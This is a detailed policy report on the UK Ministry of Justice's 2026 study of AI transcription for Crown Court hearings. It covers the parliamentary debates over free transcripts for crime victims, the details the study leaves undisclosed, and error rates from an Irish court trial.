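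HMCTS finished testing AI transcription there at the start of 2025. Asked how accurate AI transcripts of criminal proceedings were, Sackman replied on 20 January 2026 that the tribunal test had "evidenced strong accuracy", along with possible gains in efficiency. Her answer, in *Criminal Proceedings*, did not include an error rate, the number of hearings or the name of the software. The ministry had earlier called the findings "encouraging" in its action plan, according to the Law Gazette.

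Sackman's own department evidently did not take "strong" to mean good enough for a Crown Court transcript, since Mahmood was still telling MPs several months after the test ended that the technology was not there yet. A transcript with 95% of its words right could greatly help a judge write up a hearing and still contain ten times as many errors as the Crown Court contract allows. Without the accuracy figure, the tribunal test gives little indication of how much the software still had to improve.

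The tribunal tool has a different purpose. According to the Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts*, it transcribes decisions, evidence and arguments as people speak, then turns them into structured case notes and hearing documents. The unit lists three "pilot signals" but gives no figures for them: less manual note-taking, faster production of documents and more time for judges to engage with the parties. Judges have reason to welcome the help. Eastern Eye reports that the backlog of asylum appeals has reached a record 104,400, nearly double the figure a year earlier. It also reports that immigration judges are allowed to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to prepare for hearings and write decisions. Experts it cites warn that current models are unreliable and need close monitoring before the justice system adopts them widely. A judge who uses both tools could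 carry an error from the transcript into the notes and then the decision, unless the judge remembers the evidence well enough to catch it.

In June 2026 the ministry still described the tribunal software as a tool on trial, "similar" to Justice Transcribe. By the time of the explorer, which has figures to mid-September, the tool was called Judicial Transcribe and the ministry had introduced it nationally across the chamber after "successful pilots". The explorer gives no results from those pilots, and this tool's transparency record is also pending. It is unclear whether Judicial Transcribe is Justice Transcribe under another name or a separate version, which affects how much HMCTS can learn from the tribunal's experience about using Justice Transcribe in the Crown Court.

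The ministry has also begun piloting the probation tool in the criminal courts. Before some offenders are sentenced, a probation officer interviews them and writes a pre-sentence report to help the judge choose the sentence. The tool drafts notes of the interview, which the officer reviews and uses as one of several sources for the report. The ministry says the pilot will assess whether the tool makes the reports quicker to write, more consistent and better. A mistake in the notes could affect the offender's sentence, but the officer and the offender both know what was said.

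### What ministers promised about errors

MPs asked Sackman what would happen when an AI transcript of a hearing was wrong. She said in January 2026 that any expansion would include "robust processes" for identifying, challenging and correcting errors. Three days later, in a second answer titled *Criminal Proceedings*, she addressed whether AI transcripts would have the same status as human ones in appeals and judicial reviews. She wrote that HMCTS would first have to define the transcripts' status as evidence and ensure that people reviewed the text. A year after the tribunal test, the government had still not decided what legal weight AI transcripts would carry.

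Sackman relied in each case on the HMCTS principles for responsible AI. HMCTS (2026) summarises these as using AI in appropriate, safe and controlled ways, and promises that human judgment will stay central. It lists transcription among the uses it is exploring. The principles are sensible but too general for a supplier or a victim to work out from them how many errors are acceptable.

On 9 March Sackman answered a question about how much time AI transcription of hearings would save across the courts. She said in *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2026) that the ministry had not published an estimate, so court hearings have no equivalent of the probation forecast. She said the main reason for transcribing hearings was "to make justice more open and transparent", and that evaluation of efficiency, quality and user experience would guide any expansion.

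That is reasonable, because the two jobs take such different amounts of time. A probation officer may spend a quarter of an hour writing notes after a meeting. One transcription company estimates that an hour of court speech takes about five hours to type. Software could in principle save far more time per hour of speech in the Crown Court than in probation, if the draft is good enough to correct rather than retype.

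### Who can spot a mistake

Probation officers check a summary of a meeting they attended, usually while they still remember it. They can delete a statement the offender never made and add a point the software missed. The exact words seldom matter as long as the sense is right.

Attendance does not remove the risk, because busy people skim. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, which they think heavy workloads could make worse. In September 2026, Hilborne's *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* reported a warning that social workers' use of such tools was "impacting the integrity of written documents", with significant risks for the family courts. Social workers, too, would normally have been present at the conversations they were recording.

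A Crown Court transcript has to be verbatim, and many of its readers were not in the room. A complainant who stayed away after giving evidence cannot tell if the AI has left out a "not" from another witness's answer, and neither can an appeal lawyer who joins the case years later. Both would need the audio to check, and HMCTS does not send it to the public. Someone else must therefore compare the AI's text with the recording before the transcript is released, and the saving over typing depends on how many corrections that person has to make.

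## January to March 2026: Parliament debates free transcripts for victims

In January 2026 Parliament gave every victim whose case ends in a Crown Court sentence the right to a free transcript of the sentencing remarks. In March the House of Commons refused to go further. Ministers said that the courts could not cope with the extra work, that transcripts had to be perfect and that software could not yet anonymise them safely. Less than three weeks later they announced the study of Justice Transcribe.

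### The Sentencing Bill

The Sentencing Bill mainly concerned prisons and probation, but Conservative peers used it to press for wider access to sentencing remarks. Their proposal, Lords Amendment 7, would have let anyone request the remarks in a Crown Court case and required the court to supply them free within 14 days. A judge would first have had to approve the release, considering the accuracy of the record and any reporting restrictions. The court could also have published the remarks online.

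On 20 January the Commons rejected this and proposed two amendments instead, both printed in UK Parliament's *Sentencing Bill*. Amendment 7A keeps the remarks free only for victims and requires the Justice Secretary, instead of the court, to supply them. It leaves most of the detail to regulations, including the deadline, the definition of a victim, the exceptions and what a transcript may omit. The Justice Secretary must consult the Lord Chief Justice before making the regulations, and both Houses must approve them. Amendment 7B only adds the word "rules" to another clause.

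According to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, the justice minister Lord Timpson told peers the next day that their version could have added significantly to judges' work while the courts were trying to reduce their backlog. He said the government intended the regulations to set a deadline of 14 days from the request.

Baroness Hamwee, a Liberal Democrat, asked what the clause meant by remarks "relevant to" a victim. She said a victim might think everything the judge said was relevant, and that editing the remarks would make more work for the court. Timpson replied that the government meant to provide the full remarks, and that the wording was there to focus on the victims of the case rather than victims of other crimes. The only example he gave of an exception was protecting another victim's identity. Lord Marks, also a Liberal Democrat, wanted victims' close relatives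 and defendants to qualify too. He said most defendants are too worked up during sentencing to listen to the judge's reasons. Timpson said the regulations would deal with families.

The Lords accepted the Commons version, which became part of the Sentencing Act 2026. The government plans to start providing the transcripts in spring 2027. The Act settles who pays, but the 14 days remain a minister's stated intention until the regulations appear. Until then, if a victim is too ill to apply, their parent also cannot be sure of getting a transcript.

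### Twenty-eight days to question a sentence

How quickly a transcript arrives matters because of the unduly lenient sentence scheme. Under the Criminal Justice Act 1988, the Attorney General can ask the Court of Appeal to review certain Crown Court sentences that seem far too low. Victims and their families can ask the Attorney General to do this, but only within 28 days of the sentence.

The Attorney General's Office gets its own transcript, so a victim needs one mainly to decide whether to complain. A victim can tell little from the length of a sentence alone. The judge's remarks explain how serious the offence was, what counted for and against the offender, and how much a guilty plea reduced the term. A victim who missed the hearing, or was too upset to follow it, may have no other way to find this out.

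The present arrangements barely fit within the 28-day limit. Courts have 20 working days, or four weeks, to answer an application for free remarks. A victim who pays for the slowest delivery waits up to two working days for the court and 12 for the supplier, nearly three weeks in all, plus any time for a judge's approval.

A 14-day deadline would help victims who apply promptly. Someone who asks on the day of the sentence would have two weeks left to read the remarks and write to the Attorney General. Someone who first hears of the scheme in the third week could still receive the transcript too late. According to the Victims' Commissioner's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), ministers acknowledged that the main problem was that public agencies failed to tell victims the scheme exists.

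Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservatives, wanted to double the limit to 56 days. The Lords later voted for a different amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill, which would have allowed late applications in exceptional circumstances, such as when nobody had told the family about the scheme. The Victims' Commissioner supported this amendment because offenders already have that flexibility when they appeal. Another amendment would have made a named government department responsible for telling victims.

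The Commons rejected both on 25 March. It cited legal uncertainty for the first and said the second was unnecessary because the Victims' Code, which sets out the service victims should receive, already covered it. That second reason is weak if agencies are failing to follow the code. Alex Davies-Jones, the victims minister, did promise legislation on late applications, and said families had told her they did not want a simple extension.

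AI transcription would do little to help victims meet this deadline. Typing an hour of speech takes five hours, so half an hour of sentencing remarks takes about two and a half. Most of the delay must therefore come from processing the request, waiting for a judge and checking restrictions. Faster transcription matters much more for a whole trial.

### Leveson's recommendation on AI

On 4 February, two weeks after the Lords agreed to the new right, Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, published the second part of his review of the criminal courts. The government had commissioned the review because of the courts' backlog. By September 2025 nearly 80,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court, more than twice as many as in 2019, and the worst-affected courts were setting trial dates in 2030.

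In *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts*, Leveson wants magistrates' courts to record their hearings and anyone appealing from them to need the Crown Court's permission, which it would give only on a point of law. He recommends using AI to transcribe "the relevant parts of the recording" for the Crown Court to consider. He first proposed these changes to appeals in July 2025. The overview also lists transcription and translation among the technologies that should assist with hearings.

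In the review, Leveson also argues more generally that AI tools could create accurate transcripts faster and at lower cost, according to *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* (Szaniszlo, 2026). He warns that AI can invent things and says it should "augment rather than replace" human decision-making.

A machine transcript used in an appeal would need to be very accurate, since one wrong word in a magistrate's ruling could create or hide a legal error. But the extract would usually be short, and a judge who doubted a line could have the recording played. A victim reading the transcript of a seven-week trial can't check it that way. Leveson's proposal therefore gives HMCTS a good reason to test the technology, but doesn't show that it is ready for whole trials. Yates (2026) is more critical in *Reviewing The Leveson Review Part II*, calling the report a "worrisome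 turn" towards techno-optimism.

The government first responded on 24 February, when it took up Leveson's ideas on using AI to schedule hearings. The full statement, in UK Parliament's *Court Modernisation* (2026), does not mention AI transcription and leaves the remaining recommendations for later. Two weeks before Leveson reported, Sackman had told MPs that HMCTS was already piloting ways to use automated transcription across all courts, including the criminal courts. The work therefore did not originate with Leveson, although New Law Journal's *AI transcripts put to the test* (2026) presents the April study as something he had recommended.

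### Two amendments to the Victims and Courts Bill

The Victims and Courts Bill was the next opportunity to extend free transcripts. Its main purposes were to let judges punish offenders who refuse to attend their own sentencing, to restrict the parental rights of the most serious offenders, and to strengthen the Victims' Commissioner. Peers made seven changes that the government opposed, two of them about transcripts.

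Baroness Brinton, a Liberal Democrat, proposed Lords Amendment 1, and Claire Waxman, by then Victims' Commissioner for England and Wales, backed it. The amendment would have entitled victims to free transcripts of the "route to verdict" and of bail decisions and conditions in their cases within 14 days of a request, whether or not they had given evidence.

A route to verdict is a series of questions, usually in writing, that a judge gives the jury to take it through the law in order. Suppose a man on trial for rape admits having sex with the complainant but says she consented. The questions might be:

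1. Are we sure that she did not consent? If not, the verdict is not guilty. If so, go to question 2.
2. Are we sure that he did not reasonably believe she consented? If not, the verdict is not guilty. If so, the verdict is guilty.

Davies-Jones told MPs that the document would give victims "no additional insight into the decision", because they would see only the questions, and juries do not report their answers or give reasons. She was right that it cannot explain a particular acquittal, and the complainant in this example would never know which question had decided the case. But the document would show the complainant that the jury could have acquitted the defendant without rejecting her account, which would be useful if she had assumed that "not guilty" meant the jury thought she was lying.

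The other half of the amendment covered bail decisions. Magistrates make many of these, and their courts do not record hearings, so there would often have been nothing to transcribe. Davies-Jones argued that victims already had a better right under the Victims' Code, which entitles them to be told about bail outcomes and release conditions within five working days. But the Victims' Commissioner said victims were often not told about bail conditions, and the government was itself consulting on whether the notification process worked. If it does not, reliable notification would help victims more than a transcript that arrives after 14 days.

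Lords Amendment 3 would have required the Crown Court to publish sentencing remarks online within 14 days if anyone asked for them. The court would first have had to tell the victims that they could request anonymity, and then prevent readers from identifying anyone who did, including through "jigsaw identification", in which a reader works out who someone is by combining details that seem harmless on their own. Unlike the January amendment, which allowed online publication with a judge's approval, Amendment 3 would have made publication compulsory and did not mention a judge.

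The table compares these proposals with the existing scheme and with a public petition that MPs debated in the same week.

| Measure | What would be free | For whom | How fast | Position at the end of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scheme | Sentencing remarks | Victims of rape and other sexual offences, relatives of homicide victims | Answer within 20 working days | In operation |
| Lords Amendment 7, Sentencing Bill | Sentencing remarks | Anyone | 14 days | Replaced by 7A |
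| Amendment 7A, now in the Sentencing Act 2026 | Sentencing remarks | All victims in cases the Crown Court sentences | 14 days intended | Law, due to start in spring 2027 |
| Lords Amendment 1, Victims and Courts Bill | Route to verdict, bail decisions and conditions | All victims | 14 days | Rejected by the Commons |
| Lords Amendment 3, Victims and Courts Bill | Sentencing remarks, published online | Anyone | 14 days | Rejected by the Commons |
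| Petition | All court and tribunal transcripts | Anyone | No deadline | Declined by the government |

Only the petition would have covered witnesses' evidence, the barristers' speeches or the judge's summing-up. Even if every amendment had passed, a complainant quoted £30,000 for a transcript of a whole trial would still have faced that bill. Amendment 1 was the only amendment that offered complainants anything about the trial itself after an acquittal.

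### The petition debate

Daniel ShenSmith started the UK Parliament petition *Make all court and tribunal transcripts available free of charge*, which attracted 202,910 signatures. The Ministry of Justice replied on 3 March that free transcripts for everyone would create "significant financial and operational pressure" while it was preparing to provide sentencing remarks to all victims. It did not estimate the cost.

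MPs debated the petition on 23 March in Westminster Hall, where they can question a minister but cannot vote on the subject. Robbie Moore opened with the case of Fiona Goddard, whom a grooming gang in Bradford had abused for years. When her case came to court, there were more than 100 witness statements she had known nothing about. She gave evidence but did not learn most of what the case contained.

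Daniel Francis, a Labour MP, described the case of his constituent Terry Louch, whose nephew, Jay Sewell, was murdered in 2018. Louch had struggled to hear parts of the trial at the Old Bailey, and a full transcript would cost him £22,000, at £500 a day. The daily price is unremarkable, since five hours of speech comes to exactly £500 at 80p a folio, the rate that explains Juliana Terlizzi's quote. HMCTS suggested that he buy only a section, but to choose well he would have had to know already what was in the transcript. Louch replied that he could not pick out the parts he needed and would have to pay for whole days.

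Charlotte Nichols, another Labour MP, thought the government's plans and Lords Amendment 1 were both inadequate, because victims needed a transcript of the full case to work through with a therapist. But Andy Slaughter, the Labour chair of the Justice Committee, was willing to start with less and proceed stage by stage. "AI is always said to be the solution, but for once it might be," he said, according to Parallel Parliament.

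Steve Barclay, a Conservative former minister, pressed the government on what was preventing free transcripts for victims. He said Parliament could quickly change the law if that was the obstacle, and he suspected that changing the supplier contracts, if they were the problem, would cost relatively little. He also suggested giving victims material that needed no transcription, such as parts of the audio, or witness statements and other documents prepared before the trial.

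Jake Richards, the justice minister who replied, gave two main reasons for caution. The first was accuracy, because courts may use transcripts in appeals and the media may report them. When Barclay warned him against letting the perfect become the enemy of the good, Richards answered that it was "paramount that court transcripts are perfect" (Hansard, 2026).

Human typists could not meet that standard either, nor could they meet the 100% accuracy that Heidi Alexander demanded in 2024. A more defensible standard would require serious errors to be very rare, whether a person or a machine produces the transcript.

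The Court of Appeal needs a transcript it can rely on, but a victim trying to understand a trial could benefit from an imperfect one marked as unofficial. An unofficial copy could still do harm, because a false line about the complainant's own conduct might badly distress her.

Richards's other reason was anonymisation, which he said took detailed manual work and often legal advice, and could not yet be automated safely. This objection is harder to answer, because a transcript that is 99.9% accurate can still reveal a protected name. It is strongest against publishing transcripts online and weaker against giving a victim a private copy of her own case, though that copy may still contain details of another complainant or a child.

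Richards was wary of Barclay's suggestion to release recordings but agreed to look into another, giving victims the witness statements that nobody had challenged at trial. When a lawyer reads such a statement aloud, the text already exists, so giving it to the victim would involve no typing cost. This would not help with live evidence and cross-examination, where much of the dispute in a rape trial takes place.

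### The Commons vote of 25 March

Two days later the Commons voted on the Lords amendments. PoliticsHome's *Labour MPs Told To Block Amendments Giving Victims Right To Free Court* (2026) describes a letter in which Davies-Jones told Labour MPs that the courts were not prepared for the change, that it might be unaffordable and that it could affect reporting restrictions. Some of the MPs were upset at being told to oppose the amendments, and a few met Ministry of Justice officials or ministers to discuss it.

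The Commons rejected Amendment 1 by 291 votes to 158 and Amendment 3 by 286 to 163. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) lists no Labour MP among those who voted to keep either amendment. According to PoliticsHome, 112 Labour MPs did not vote on Amendment 1. Some were probably absent rather than abstaining deliberately. Even if all 112 had voted with the opposition, the government would have won by 291 to 270.

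UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* records that the Commons gave the same reason for both rejections, which was that each would "impose undue pressure on the resources" of HMCTS and the Judicial Office, which supports the judges. This is unconvincing for the route to verdict, because Davies-Jones had told MPs that it was typically a very short document, which a court can copy cheaply. Where the judge gave the directions only aloud, someone would have to find and transcribe that part of the recording, but it would be a small fraction of a trial.

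The objection to Amendment 3 was stronger. The amendment would have given the court 14 days to obtain the transcript, contact every relevant victim, allow them time to reply, remove anything that could identify them and publish the result. Davies-Jones said trained staff still had to review each transcript by hand because AI tools could not reliably anonymise the "complex and sensitive material" that criminal courts hear. She feared the extra work would take staff away from preparing the free remarks already promised for 2027.

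Nick Timothy, the shadow Justice Secretary, dismissed her explanation as excuses and compared her to the driver of a broken-down train telling passengers that it was moving. He wanted sentencing remarks published online so that journalists and the public could look for patterns across cases, which private copies for victims do not allow. Barclay said ministers were contradicting themselves by promising to go further while insisting that technical obstacles prevented it. Both positions can be true if the obstacles are temporary, but Davies-Jones gave no date for removing them.

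Davies-Jones told MPs that the government was "willing to go further" and would see what more it could do when the Bill returned to the Lords. She raised transcripts for cases that end in acquittal as a possible next step, but asked whether they should be the first priority. Peers took up the question again on 15 April, the day after the ministry announced its AI study.

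## April 2026: the study is announced and the Victims and Courts Bill becomes law

When the Ministry of Justice announced the study on 14 April, it committed only to research. It did not promise that the Crown Court would use AI transcripts, that victims would pay less or that anyone outside government would see the results. The next day a minister told the House of Lords that the government was "now going further through the study". Two weeks later the Victims and Courts Bill became law without either of the transcript amendments peers had added.

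### The two questions

HMCTS wants to find out whether Justice Transcribe can produce Crown Court transcripts to the required accuracy, and whether it is faster and cheaper than the contracted suppliers. The ministry says the findings will inform national plans to modernise the courts and could "significantly reduce" the fees victims pay.

HMCTS needs to measure accuracy and cost for the same way of working. Having a person check the draft against the recording makes the transcript more accurate but uses up much of the saving. A study that measured accuracy with checking and cost without it would make the tool look better than it is.

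In the same announcement Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, spoke of "deploying AI in the courtroom", as though the government had already decided to use the tool. Her phrase also suggests live transcription, which is how the immigration tribunal uses its software, but suppliers make a victim's transcript from the stored recording after the hearing. The Victims' Commissioner called the work a pilot, and Jess Brown-Fuller, the Liberal Democrat justice spokesperson, called it a trial "in courtrooms". None of these descriptions makes clear whether HMCTS is transcribing hearings live or from old recordings.

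### What the ministry has not disclosed

The announcement omits most of what an outsider would need in order to judge the results.

| Missing detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number and type of hearings | A judge reading out sentencing remarks is much easier to transcribe than a distressed witness under cross-examination |
| Live or recorded audio | HMCTS can test recordings of finished cases without disturbing a trial, but live use would need equipment and procedures in each courtroom |
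| The text used for comparison | Existing transcripts contain typists' errors, which would count against a machine that got the words right |
| Who checks the output | The ministry built the tool and the suppliers have contracts to lose, so both have an interest in the result |
| The pass mark | Suppliers must reach 99.5%, but in 2025 Sackman promised only "a similar level" for AI |
| The end date | The right to free sentencing remarks starts in spring 2027 and the supplier agreement ends that June |
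| Publication | Ministers gave no error rates for their earlier voice-to-text pilots or for the tribunal test |

The choice of hearings alone could decide whether the tool passes. Suppose it got 99.8% of a judge's words right and 95% of a witness's. It would easily meet the 99.5% standard on sentencing remarks. In a trial where witnesses spoke a fifth of the words, and everyone else was as easy to transcribe as the judge, its accuracy would be about 98.8%, with more than twice as many errors as the contract allows. A single average from the real study could hide a similar gap.

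Ministers added a few details over the next two weeks. Baroness Brinton, the Liberal Democrat peer behind one of the transcript amendments, told the Lords that the study would cover redaction, which the ministry had not mentioned in its announcement. Sackman confirmed this on 23 April, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Schedule 2* (2026), a record of a Commons committee debate. She said AI's ability to redact "has to be properly studied". She also said she did not want judges to spend much time checking transcripts for accuracy, which implies that HMCTS should count any such checking as a drawback.

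Ministers described the courts involved slightly differently. On 20 April the victims minister, Alex Davies-Jones, told MPs that the government was "commencing" a study in "the criminal courts", according to UK Parliament. That term includes magistrates' courts, which do not record their hearings. Eight days later Sackman said the findings would identify what was possible "in a Crown court setting", according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 12* (2026). Sackman's description is probably more accurate, since it matches the announcement.

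Neither minister provided any of the information missing from the table. On 30 June a justice minister told MPs that the ministry was adopting AI "at pace" and that it would be "a game changer in the years to come", according to Westminster Brief, a website that republishes parliamentary debates. In October the National Audit Office examined only the use of Justice Transcribe in probation. As of early December 2026, the ministry does not appear to have published any results from the Crown Court study.

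### Cheaper transcripts and free ones

On the day of the announcement, the Law Society Gazette reported that, according to the ministry, victims would receive free machine-generated transcripts if the scheme succeeded. *His Majesty’s Courts & Tribunals Service to trial Justice Transcribe service* (So, 2026) repeated the claim for Canadian readers.

The published announcement does not support it. The ministry wrote of "lower cost" and reduced fees. An official may have told the Gazette more than the announcement contained. The confusion may also have come from a statement the ministry included from Charlotte Schreurs, founder of the Open Justice For All campaign. She said she had long wanted transcripts to be "easily and freely accessible" to victims and welcomed the use of AI "to make this happen".

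Even if the tool works, ministers will have to decide whether the victim or the state pays for the computing, checking and redaction. They could also make transcripts free without AI by paying the suppliers' bills. A commentary in the Law Gazette listed this first among the options immediately open to the government, but acknowledged that it was the most expensive.

Some coverage also failed to clearly separate the study from the free sentencing remarks due in spring 2027, which come from the Sentencing Act that Parliament had already passed. The ministry had mentioned the study and the remarks in the same announcement, along with two Bills then before Parliament. New Law Journal described the free remarks as a pledge by the ministry to waive the fee, and the Victims’ Commissioner (2026) wrote that the government had "also announced" them. A reader could easily conclude that the remarks depended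 on the study or on the Victims and Courts Bill. Victims will be entitled to them even if Justice Transcribe fails, because suppliers can go on typing them.

### Support with conditions

Claire Waxman, the Victims' Commissioner, welcomed the study, and her office called it a campaign win for Open Justice For All. She also asked courts to explain sentences clearly and meaningfully to victims and families when judges pass them. Even a perfect transcript may leave a victim confused if the judge's remarks are full of legal terms. A better explanation in court would also help people who never order a transcript, provided they attend or someone passes it on.

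In her published statement, Schreurs set no conditions. She said victims needed transcripts "to understand what was said and to be able to move on", and that transcripts would also make the courts more accountable. Private copies could do much to help victims in this way, but the public can hold courts to account only if it can read the transcripts too. The Law Society Gazette noted that the government had not decided who else would have access.

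The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, was more cautious. Its vice president, Brett Dixon, wanted the research to assess the effects on accuracy, fairness and confidentiality, and to establish what training staff would need. He cited a February 2026 report on AI transcription by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. According to So, Dixon said AI could remove a barrier to transparency if the government showed that it operated "fairly and without negative impact". Fairness matters because a tool with high average accuracy could still make many more mistakes with some speakers than with others.

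Dixon also said the courts must keep the audio so that people can check the transcripts. HMCTS does not send recordings to the public, so this would help a victim only if someone with access checked a disputed passage for her.

Katie Wheatley, a defence solicitor and partner at the law firm Bindmans, said cheaper transcripts would benefit everyone with an interest in a case "provided they are accurate". She expected the study to explore how to verify accuracy and how to protect sensitive material, such as recordings of hearings the judge has closed to the public. The need to protect this material could restrict which software HMCTS can use. If Justice Transcribe sends audio to an outside company's speech recognition service, as another government tool does, HMCTS will have to decide whether to allow this for recordings of closed hearings.

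The ministry addressed none of these conditions in the announcement beyond its general reference to accuracy standards. Later statements covered redaction and "appropriate safeguards" but did not specify the safeguards.

### The Lords debate of 15 April

Baroness Levitt, the justice minister in the Lords, asked peers to give up Amendment 1, on free transcripts of bail decisions and the route to verdict, and Amendment 3, on publishing sentencing remarks online. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), she said the duties "risk being unworkable" and would cause delay. She wanted the government to make only commitments it could deliver, and offered the study as evidence that it was still making progress.

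Brinton had decided not to put Amendment 1 forward again. She thanked Levitt for discussions about what was practical and for the study announced the day before. She accepted that the amendment would have put pressure on the courts while transcripts remained so expensive, and promised to hold the government to account for the study's results. Her colleagues in the Commons had already tabled an amendment on transcripts to another Bill.

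The timing suggests that the study was part of an agreement. Parliament's list of motions for the debate, dated 14 April, includes no motion from Brinton on transcripts, so she probably knew about the study before the public did. Brown-Fuller later told MPs that there had been "robust negotiations" over transcripts and that ministers "have agreed to" the trial.

Brinton also said victims were too often told that staying to watch after giving evidence would look bad, because the jury might think them "ghoulish or, worse, vindictive". Levitt said she had personal experience of this and would see what she could do. Courts could reduce this problem without any technology, and a victim who feels able to stay, perhaps behind a screen, has less need to buy a transcript afterwards.

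Lord Keen, for the Conservatives, was not satisfied with a study and insisted on Amendment 3. He argued that victims, journalists and the public needed to see why judges passed the sentences they did, particularly in cases involving grooming gangs, into which the government had launched an inquiry that week. He reminded Levitt that Davies-Jones had promised in March to see what more the government could do in the Lords. He said the government had done nothing about his amendment since then except reject it.

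Brinton opposed him on safety grounds. Under Amendment 3, the court would have had to contact victims within a short period, and victims would have had to ask formally for anonymity. She said such notifications already fail in other parts of the system, and that the proposal made victims "the afterthought". This is a serious objection to publishing remarks online, where anyone could see a mistake. But it applied equally in March, when, by Keen's count, 55 Liberal Democrat peers and 56 Liberal Democrat MPs voted for the same amendment. Keen said there "may have been a little wobble since", and the negotiations with ministers probably contributed to it.

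According to UK Parliament, peers rejected Keen's motion by 260 votes to 209, but later that day they defeated the government by 270 to 200 on another of his motions, about the costs of private prosecutions. The Liberal Democrats supported the second motion. Turnout was almost the same for both votes, but Keen's side gained 61 votes and the government lost 60. The simplest explanation is that about 60 peers, most of them Liberal Democrats, voted with the government on transcripts and against it on prosecutions. With their support, Keen could have sent Amendment 3 back to the Commons.

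### What became law

When the Bill returned to the Commons on 20 April, transcripts were no longer in dispute. Davies-Jones said the government was "acutely aware" that it needed to consider how else to help victims learn what had happened in court, particularly in cases that end without a conviction, but she gave no timetable. Brown-Fuller welcomed the study and said technology could clearly deal with the cost of redaction. Ministers had told both Houses in March that AI could not yet anonymise criminal cases reliably, so the study will have to establish whether it can.

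By then the two Houses disagreed only about private prosecutions. The Lords considered the government's compromise on 23 April, and the Bill received Royal Assent on 29 April, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

The Victims and Courts Act 2026 includes neither transcript amendment, so it gives victims no new right to a transcript. The government's press release, *Victims come first in new justice law*, highlights other measures, including more time for victims to challenge lenient sentences.

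The extra time could help victims who are waiting for a transcript. The old limit under the unduly lenient sentence scheme was 28 days. The motions for 15 April set out the new rule, which has three main parts:

- The Court of Appeal may accept a late application from the Attorney General within six months of the sentence, if a victim or bereaved relative asked for it and accepting it is in the interests of justice.
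- If the request reaches the Attorney General in the last 14 days of the six months, the Attorney General has 14 days from receiving it to apply.
- The rule covers only sentences passed after it comes into force.

The Victims' Code must also provide for telling victims about the scheme. A victim who receives the judge's sentencing remarks in the fifth week is no longer automatically too late. But the Court of Appeal must accept that a late application is in the interests of justice, so asking within 28 days is still much safer.

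### How far the study replaced a legal right

Brinton gave the study as one of her reasons for not pursuing Amendment 1, so politically it took the amendment's place, but it could deliver very little of what the amendment offered. According to Parallel Parliament's *Youth Offending* (2026), Levitt had told peers in March that judges almost always give the jury the route to verdict on paper, "unless the printer is broken". Many of the bail decisions come from magistrates' courts, where there would be no recording for the software to transcribe.

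Brinton gave up the small, definite benefit of the amendment, but the study could lead to something much more valuable. If Justice Transcribe makes it cheap to transcribe a whole trial, it will help the complainants who received quotes of £20,000 or £30,000.

The study was also an easy concession for ministers. The pilot work Sackman had described in January was already one of 15 "AI Exemplar" projects across government, so some version of the study would probably have gone ahead without the Bill. The Liberal Democrats gained a public commitment that they could quote back to ministers.

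The study also came up in the Commons committee on the Courts and Tribunals Bill, which provides for recording in magistrates' courts. On 23 April Brown-Fuller proposed that victims should get free transcripts of those hearings within 14 days. She told the committee about Charlotte Meijer, a campaigner who had left a magistrates' court after giving evidence because the defendant's family and friends were sitting there. Meijer learned by telephone that the court had found him not guilty, and when she asked for a transcript, there was none. Sackman replied that the Bill already gave the Justice Secretary a discretionary power to direct that people receive free transcripts, and that the study would provide evidence for deciding how far to extend them. The committee rejected the proposal by eight votes to five.

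Five days later Brown-Fuller proposed free transcripts of bail decisions and of judges' summings-up. Sackman again referred to the study. She also argued that a summing-up would add little for many victims and might confuse them, because the judge gives it before the jury deliberates and so it cannot explain the verdict. But a summing-up summarises the evidence, including any that a complainant missed after leaving the courtroom. Kieran Mullan, the Conservative shadow justice minister, thought judges would usually have written such remarks down, so staff could check a transcript quickly. Brown-Fuller withdrew the proposal without a vote.

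If the Lords had held out over Amendment 1, it would probably still not have become law, since the Commons had rejected it by a majority of 133, but they might have obtained a written commitment. The government had also rejected the Lords' amendments on lenient sentences and private prosecutions in March, and in April it put its own versions of both into the Bill. It accepted no legal duty on transcripts, not even one to report the study's findings to Parliament. Brinton had wanted a similar duty covering support for families of people murdered abroad. She dropped it when ministers promised a review and said they would publish it in 2027, but they made no such promise about the transcription study.

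## Tests of machine transcription in 2025 and 2026: error rates in courts and interviews

The ministry has not yet published results for Justice Transcribe. The closest recent test comes from Ireland, where software had an error rate of 2.2% on recordings of court hearings. At that rate, a transcript of one hour of speech, or 9,000 words, would contain 198 errors, more than four times the 45 that the accuracy standard allows. Tests on harder audio have found much higher error rates. A person can correct a machine's draft, but many of the errors that change the meaning are hard to find because they read naturally.

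### The Irish courts

The Irish Courts Service tested AI transcription software on audio from courthouses across the country to see whether it could cope with strong regional accents and local expressions, according to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026). People then checked more than 30,000 words by hand, a little over three hours of speech, and counted 585 errors.

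These figures do not quite match the published rate of 2.2%. Dividing 585 errors by 30,000 words gives 1.95%, and a larger sample would make the rate lower still. A rate of 2.2% would require about 26,600 words. The Courts Service may have left some words out of the calculation, or it may have averaged the rates for each recording, which gives a short, bad recording as much weight as a long, clear one. The difference hardly matters for the Crown Court, since 1.95% still means 176 errors an hour.

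How the checkers worked matters more, because the true error rate could be higher than 2.2% if they read the machine's text while listening. The text could have influenced what they heard, and they would have missed some errors. If they instead typed their own text from the audio and compared it with the machine's, they would have found nearly every difference. The description in TheStory.ie, "manually checked", fits either method.

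The Courts Service found that poor audio caused far more trouble than regional accents. It has a separate project to improve courtroom sound. It could also give the software dictionaries of local expressions, and the Crown Court could give it lists of names from the case papers.

Judges and staff will use the Irish tool to find a passage in, for example, a five-hour sitting without listening to all of it. The tool will not replace typists, and the Courts Service tells users not to rely on the text without checking the audio. About 198 errors an hour are acceptable for this purpose because users can play the recording once they find the right place, but a victim who receives only the text cannot check it this way.

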